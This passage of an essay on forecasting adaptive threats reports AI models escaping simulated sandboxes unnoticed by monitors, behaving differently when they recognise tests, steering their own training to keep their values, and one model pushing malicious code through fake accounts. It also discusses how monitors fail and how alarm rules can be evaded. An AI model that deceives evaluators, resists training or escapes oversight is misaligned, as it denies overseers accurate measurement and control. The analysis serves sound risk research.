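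The 25% figure is therefore a weak forecast. It also falls outside the range where EleutherAI trusts the model, since the equations assume that cooperative labour greatly outnumbers uncooperative labour. A large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one instead of evading it, and developers who saw it might move money from building AI to suppressing misbehaviour.

Most of the rates in the model are constants, including leakage, each pool's ability to propagate itself, the speed of repairs and even evasion. If uncooperative labour spends half its effort on evasion and cooperative labour spends a tenth on monitoring, the evasion advantage stays at five to one throughout. The model therefore can't represent a system that behaves well until the monitors are weak enough. EleutherAI lists more than a dozen limits. One of the more important is that the model treats all the misbehaviour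 that laboratories observe today as self-propagating, which is false and makes the result too pessimistic. The model also assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative work by mistake, ignores sources outside the laboratories, such as cybercrime, and relies on weak evidence for current observability, leakage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring.

Its most useful contribution may be a proposal for measuring O, in which developers would keep old models and rerun newer audits on them. If the original audit found misbehaviour in 5% of tasks and a better one finds it in 10%, the original detected at most half, and perhaps less, because the new audit misses some too. EleutherAI reports that newer audits did find more misbehaviour in Anthropic's models. Cheng gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which proved better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its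 reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Indicators from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, also applies population models to AI, deriving three indicators of risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. An indicator requires less than EleutherAI's simulation does, because it describes a system's current state and need not predict the system's whole future path.

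A standard question in ecology is whether a rare newcomer will multiply in an established community, and EleutherAI's equations allow the same question. With no leakage and little human labour, a very small uncooperative pool grows only if

(its rate of reproduction relative to the cooperative pool) × (1 − f) > 1

If developers fix 20% of misbehaviour, uncooperative systems would have to propagate 25% better than cooperative ones to gain a foothold. An overseer could track the share of misbehaviour fixed and the propagation advantage without relying on the 25% plateau. But both numbers come from measured behaviour, and AI systems, unlike the plants and fish that ecologists count, may behave differently when they are measured. If that makes the measurements misleading, any indicator built from them will be misleading too.

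### Whether today's models are strategic enough to matter

To exploit a test, a system must recognise it, work out what the testers want, and hide what it would otherwise do. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes testing for these abilities directly. A model that can't work out its own situation or get around oversight very likely couldn't deceive its developers once deployed, whatever its aims. The paper made this case for the Gemini models of its time. The approach is attractive because it doesn't rely on the model behaving well, and a model would need much of the ability being tested to fail on purpose.

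The AISI incident also counts against the idea that models strategically behave well when they suspect a test, because Mythos 5 misbehaved there despite repeatedly reasoning that it was in one. Models' conduct may also be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

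*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes recent models' behavior as "sparks of scheming", too poorly integrated to count as actual scheming. The models often express well-meaning motives. GLM-5.3 expressed concern that dishonest shortcuts would contaminate its training data, and Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to keep its values.

When a model changes its answers because it expects training to act on them, its behavior in training is no longer exchangeable with its behavior in use. This undermines measurement just as much if the model's motive is good. Google's training run showed that the same damage can occur without a coherent plan.

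The argument from inability is also quickly becoming outdated. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has none to check when the model solves a problem without writing down its working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

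In another experiment, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The right figure for a risk model depends on whether refusal is as stable as skill, because an attacker who finds a way around the refusals moves the rate from 16% towards 45% without making the AI any more capable. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

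Better conduct in tests is hard to interpret. AISI notes that its counts of cheating are lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. They can therefore fall while the true rate rises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of the July test. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognised the evaluation. Both predict less misconduct in the test but different rates in use, so more tests of the same kind can't decide between them. Removing the signs of a test might settle the question, if researchers can find them all.

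## When fixed parameters are good enough, and what to use when they are not

Some rates stay fairly steady even though attackers can change what they do. The best current example comes from software flaws, where attackers' opportunities more than doubled within a year.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Researchers using AI tools flooded the public register of software flaws in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by November 13, while another count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Over the same part of 2026, VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers have used, equal to about 1.4% of the number published.

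That percentage had barely changed since the summer. Garrity (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, also 1.4% of those published. A forecaster in July who held the share at 1.4%, and somehow knew how many flaws researchers would publish, would have predicted 1,403 exploited flaws for November 13, within 3% of the catalogue's figure. A forecaster who held the monthly number of exploited flaws at its first-half level would have predicted about 870.

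If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total grows, the number exploited grows too. At 1.4%, 48,150 flaws would include 674 exploited ones, and 100,222 would include 1,403, about twice as many. The actual rise was smaller because the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts the number first exploited in 2025 at 884, or 1.8% of the flaws published. The 2026 count was already 54% higher with almost seven weeks left in the year. The share had been falling since late 2023, when it was 2.7%, and was steady only within 2026, a much shorter period than "stable" suggests.

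Other catalogues give different trends. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% while published flaws rose 105%. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The website Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, since published flaws have increased partly because more organisations have gained the right to register them. All these counts show attackers using more flaws than before, but the size of the increase varies.

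The 1.4% figure is also not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw, because many of the flaws they first exploit in a given year were published in earlier years. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 attackers exploited 422 of the flaws published that year, about 1%. That share may rise, because many flaws from the autumn of 2026 have not been public long enough for attackers to get to them.

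The share did not change, but the median time from a flaw's publication to its first recorded exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A company that installed every fix 100 days after the flaw's publication would have done so before most first attacks in 2025, but after most of them in the first half of 2026.

Individual attackers can adapt much faster than that. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes decoy medical-records servers that VulnCheck put online in November. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the public register, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses over the next 23 days. A catalogue of exploited flaws would have only a handful of entries for those attacks. Its total can also stay the same while attackers constantly switch from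 one flaw to another, provided somebody is still using the flaws they drop.

### Scores for individual flaws

A company can't use the 1.4% to decide which flaws to fix first. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores daily. A statistical model trained on past exploitation attempts calculates them from features such as the software's maker, the type of flaw and whether attack code is public.

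FIRST tested the third version of EPSS on data from October 2023, comparing it with the usual severity score, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures how bad a flaw is rather than how likely an attack is. The test covered the 139,473 published flaws that had a score under the version of the severity scale then in use. Over 30 days, sensors detected attempts to exploit 3,852 of them.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixes that went to attacked flaws |
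|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or higher | About 80,000 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or higher | About 3,700 | 63% | 65% |

EPSS covered about three quarters as many attacked flaws with a twentieth of the work. The scores came before the attacks, so this was a genuine forecast. However, FIRST was assessing its own system and could count only the attacks that the sensors detected.

Attackers can also read the scores, which public sites such as 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker* list next to each flaw. If companies all fix everything above 10%, a flaw at 9% becomes more attractive, just as $9,500 transfers did for the bank's thieves. There is little direct evidence that attackers shift to lower-scored flaws, and some indirect evidence that they mostly don't. In the first week of September 2026, the sensors behind Zero Day Clock were still recording attempts to exploit flaws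 published in 2017 and 2018, which careful companies had fixed years before. An automated scan takes almost no effort, so its operator has little reason to skip flaws that most targets have fixed. EPSS also predicts attempts rather than successes, so fixing a flaw does little to make its score less accurate.

A capable group choosing one valuable target has more reason to avoid high-scoring flaws, but its choice would barely change an average over thousands of flaws. An analyst could look for the effect by checking whether flaws scored at 9% start being attacked more than 9% of the time once many companies adopt a 10% cut-off. Unpublished flaws have no score, and in the first half of 2026, 23% of newly exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published.

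### Crime that doesn't move around the corner

Criminologists use the term displacement for an attacker's switch to another place, time, target or method, and they have looked for it far more often than terrorism researchers have. In a 2009 review, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers gathered 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras, which together made 574 checks for displacement. They found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% they found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime that the measure did not directly target also fell. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime. A 2011 systematic review of focused policing by Bowers and colleagues similarly found that surrounding areas were more likely to improve than to get worse.

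In ordinary crime, this is partly because many offenders take opportunities near places they know, and they know other places less well. They also tend not to know exactly where the extra protection ends, so some avoid the next street too.

Most of these evaluations measured crime in neighbouring areas, and many counted only the same kind of crime. Counting hijackings at less protected airports, for example, would miss a switch to kidnapping like the one that followed airport screening. The reviews are strong evidence that burglary prevention schemes rarely just move burglary nearby, but much weaker evidence about how organised groups with a choice of methods respond.

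Car theft shows how much a defence's effect depends on which targets it leaves unprotected. West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Thieves there took fewer new cars and more old ones, which were a close substitute, and the total hardly improved for years.

### Five conditions

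Part of the difference between these cases and the failures fits into one formula. Suppose a defence blocks attacks that would have cost a certain amount over the forecast period, and a fixed-parameter forecast counts all of it as saved. Let a be the share of that loss caused by attackers who notice the defence, and b the share of those attackers who have a usable substitute. Let r be the harm from the substitute relative to the original, τ the time needed to switch and H the length of the forecast. The fraction of the saving that disappears is then

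a × b × r × (1 − τ/H), or zero if τ is longer than H

If 80% of attackers notice the defence, half of those have an equally harmful substitute, and switching takes six months, a one-year forecast overstates the saving by 20%. A five-year forecast overstates it by 36%, and a six-month forecast is correct. The overstatement depends on whether attackers can see the defence, whether they have close substitutes, and how long switching takes compared with the forecast period. The formula multiplies a term for each of these conditions, so the overstatement is zero if any term is zero.

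The formula gives an average, which is informative only if many attackers decide independently. If 1,000 equally active attackers each have a 40% chance of switching, the share who switch will nearly always be between 37% and 43%. With four attackers, there is a fair chance that none will switch and a fair chance that three or more will. A thousand attackers who learn from the same message board can behave more like four. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so after a few of them had made discoveries.

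It also matters whether the forecast is for the average loss or the worst one. Suppose an insurer pays $100 million a year in routine claims and has a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion catastrophe. If attackers double that chance to 4%, the expected annual loss rises from $200 million to $300 million. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 82% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one, so a decade without one barely helps distinguish the two rates. Meanwhile, routine claims could match the forecast every year.

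The answers under these conditions differ greatly between two AI threats. In the first, criminals use AI to turn published flaws into attacks on thousands of firms, and a security company wants to know how many flaws they will exploit next quarter. In the second, an AI developer uses a model internally and wants to know the chance that it will commit a catastrophic act next year.

| Condition | Criminals exploiting published flaws | A model that recognises some tests |
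|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker see the defence? | In part: the fixes are public, but who has installed them is not | Often |
| Are there close substitutes? | Yes, mainly other published flaws, which the forecast total includes | Yes, the same act outside a test |
| How long does switching take? | Often days | No time |
| Who causes the loss? | Many separate groups | One model, whose copies tend to act alike |
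| Average or tail? | The average | The tail |

Attackers who exploit published flaws can switch quickly from one flaw to another. A model can still assume that they exploit a fixed share of those flaws, because switching leaves the total about the same. Forecasters can often make a number more stable by counting a category wide enough to include the likely substitutes. The fixed share would fail if criminals switched from published flaws to stolen passwords, or if AI made it much easier to exploit flaws that have so far been too much trouble.

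The model that recognises tests meets none of these conditions. A developer can rely on a steady rate of bad behaviour only if something else prevents the harm, such as the limited capabilities that led METR to judge that the risk in July 2026 was low.

### Re-estimation and alarms

The simplest remedy for a moving rate is to update it often. One common method is

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest observation

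In the insurer's pool of 1,000 firms, suppose a new method of attack raises yearly claims from 20 to 60. With w at 0.5, the estimate rises to 40 after one year and 50 after two. With w at 0.1, it is only 28 after two years. But a higher w also makes the estimate noisier. In years when nothing has changed, chance moves it by about 2.6 claims with w at 0.5, compared with 1.0 with w at 0.1. Credibility weighting involves the same trade-off between speed and noise.

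A change detector keeps the old estimate until enough evidence builds up against it. Suppose an insurer expects about 1.7 claims a month. Each month it adds the number of claims to a running score and subtracts three, resetting the score to zero if it goes negative. It raises an alarm when the score reaches five. If claims are independent, false alarms come more than 60 years apart on average. If the claim rate triples, the alarm comes after about three months. If the rate rises by only half, the alarm takes more than three years on average, because the detector is set to keep false alarms rare.

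An attacker who learns the rule can hold claims at three a month, which keeps the score at zero indefinitely. That is 36 claims a year, 80% above the forecast. The insurer can hide the rule or vary it at random, but these alarms are most reliable when nobody is trying to avoid triggering them. They also respond only after losses occur, so they are of little use against a single catastrophic attack.

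### Regimes and scenarios

A regime-switching model has a separate rate for each of several states and probabilities of moving between them. Suppose the insurer expects 20 claims in a calm year and 60 in an active one. A calm year has a 10% chance of being followed by an active one, and an active year has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The forecast for next year is then 24 claims after a calm year and 40 after an active one, whereas an ordinary average would give the same forecast in both cases.

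A regime-switching model suits threats that come in waves, such as the quieter and more violent periods that Enders and Sandler found in the terrorism record. It needs a lot of data, and an insurer with 15 years of claims may have seen only two changes of state. It also includes only the states that somebody has already described. If a new kind of attack causes 200 claims in a year, the model will treat that year as an extraordinarily unlucky active one.

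Scenario bounds estimate how bad losses could plausibly get, without using probabilities. Robust optimisation, which produced the split budget in the two-attack example, is a formal version. Preparing for the worst plausible case costs money. If the insurer holds enough capital for 60 claims instead of 24, at $100,000 each, it ties up another $3.6 million. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the insurer's costs rise by $360,000 a year, or 18% of the $2 million in claims it ordinarily expects.

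### Learning against chance and against an opponent

Randomised defences, such as the airport's guard schedule, don't require a forecast of where the attacker will go, but they give up some protection against attackers who never adapt. Online learning theory quantifies what a defender gains in return when facing the same choice repeatedly. It measures performance by regret, which is how much worse the defender did than if they had used the best single option, chosen with hindsight, every time.

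Suppose a security team can search one of two queues each day, emailed files or uploaded files, and finds out nothing about the other. On each day the email queue has a 60% chance of containing an attack and the upload queue a 40% chance, independently of everything else. Always searching email would be best, but the team doesn't know that. It has to search uploads now and then to make sure, and each such day costs it 0.2 of an attack on average. It needs fewer and fewer of these checks as evidence builds up. For the best learning rules, regret over T days grows in the long run like

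2.5 × ln T

Herbert Robbins and Tze Leung Lai proved in 1985 that no rule that learns well across all problems of this kind can beat that rate. Some rules that achieve it use no randomness.

An attacker, unlike chance, can know the team's rule and its past searches, and put one attack a day in whichever queue it will do more harm. If the rule involves no randomness, the attacker can work out each day's search in advance and use the other queue, so the team catches nothing in T days. One of the queues must have received at least T/2 of the attacks, so always searching that queue would have caught at least T/2. Any rule without randomness, however sophisticated, therefore has a regret of at least T/2.

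The team can avoid this by choosing each day's queue at random and adjusting the odds as it learns. A standard rule called Exp3 raises a queue's odds after a successful search there, and raises them more if the team rarely searches that queue. Exp3's expected regret is at most about 1.7 × √T, even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as the attacker has to act before the draw.

| Days | Random attacks, best rules | Opponent, randomised rule | Opponent, any rule without randomness |
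|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 17 | At most 53 | At least 500 |
| 10,000 | About 23 | At most 167 | At least 5,000 |
| 100,000 | About 28 | At most 527 | At least 50,000 |

Average regret per day shrinks towards zero for the best rules against chance and for the randomised rule against an opponent, but it never falls below one half for a predictable rule against an opponent.

Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin showed that the team doesn't need to know in advance whether attacks are random or chosen by an opponent. The regret of their rule, published in full in 2021, grows over T decisions like ln T in the first case and like √T in the second. A defender who makes the same small choice thousands of times, such as which files to search or which logs to read, can therefore guard against an adaptive attacker while losing very little when attacks are random.

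Low regret does not mean low losses. If the attacker splits the attacks evenly between the queues, a team that catches half of them has no regret, but the other half still get through. Regret also compares the team's results with what a fixed choice would have achieved against the same attacks. But if the team had searched email every day, the attacker would have sent everything to uploads, so Lucas's objection applies here too. The guarantees also assume that each day's loss is capped and that there will be many more days to learn from, and an attack that ruins the company on the third day violates both assumptions.
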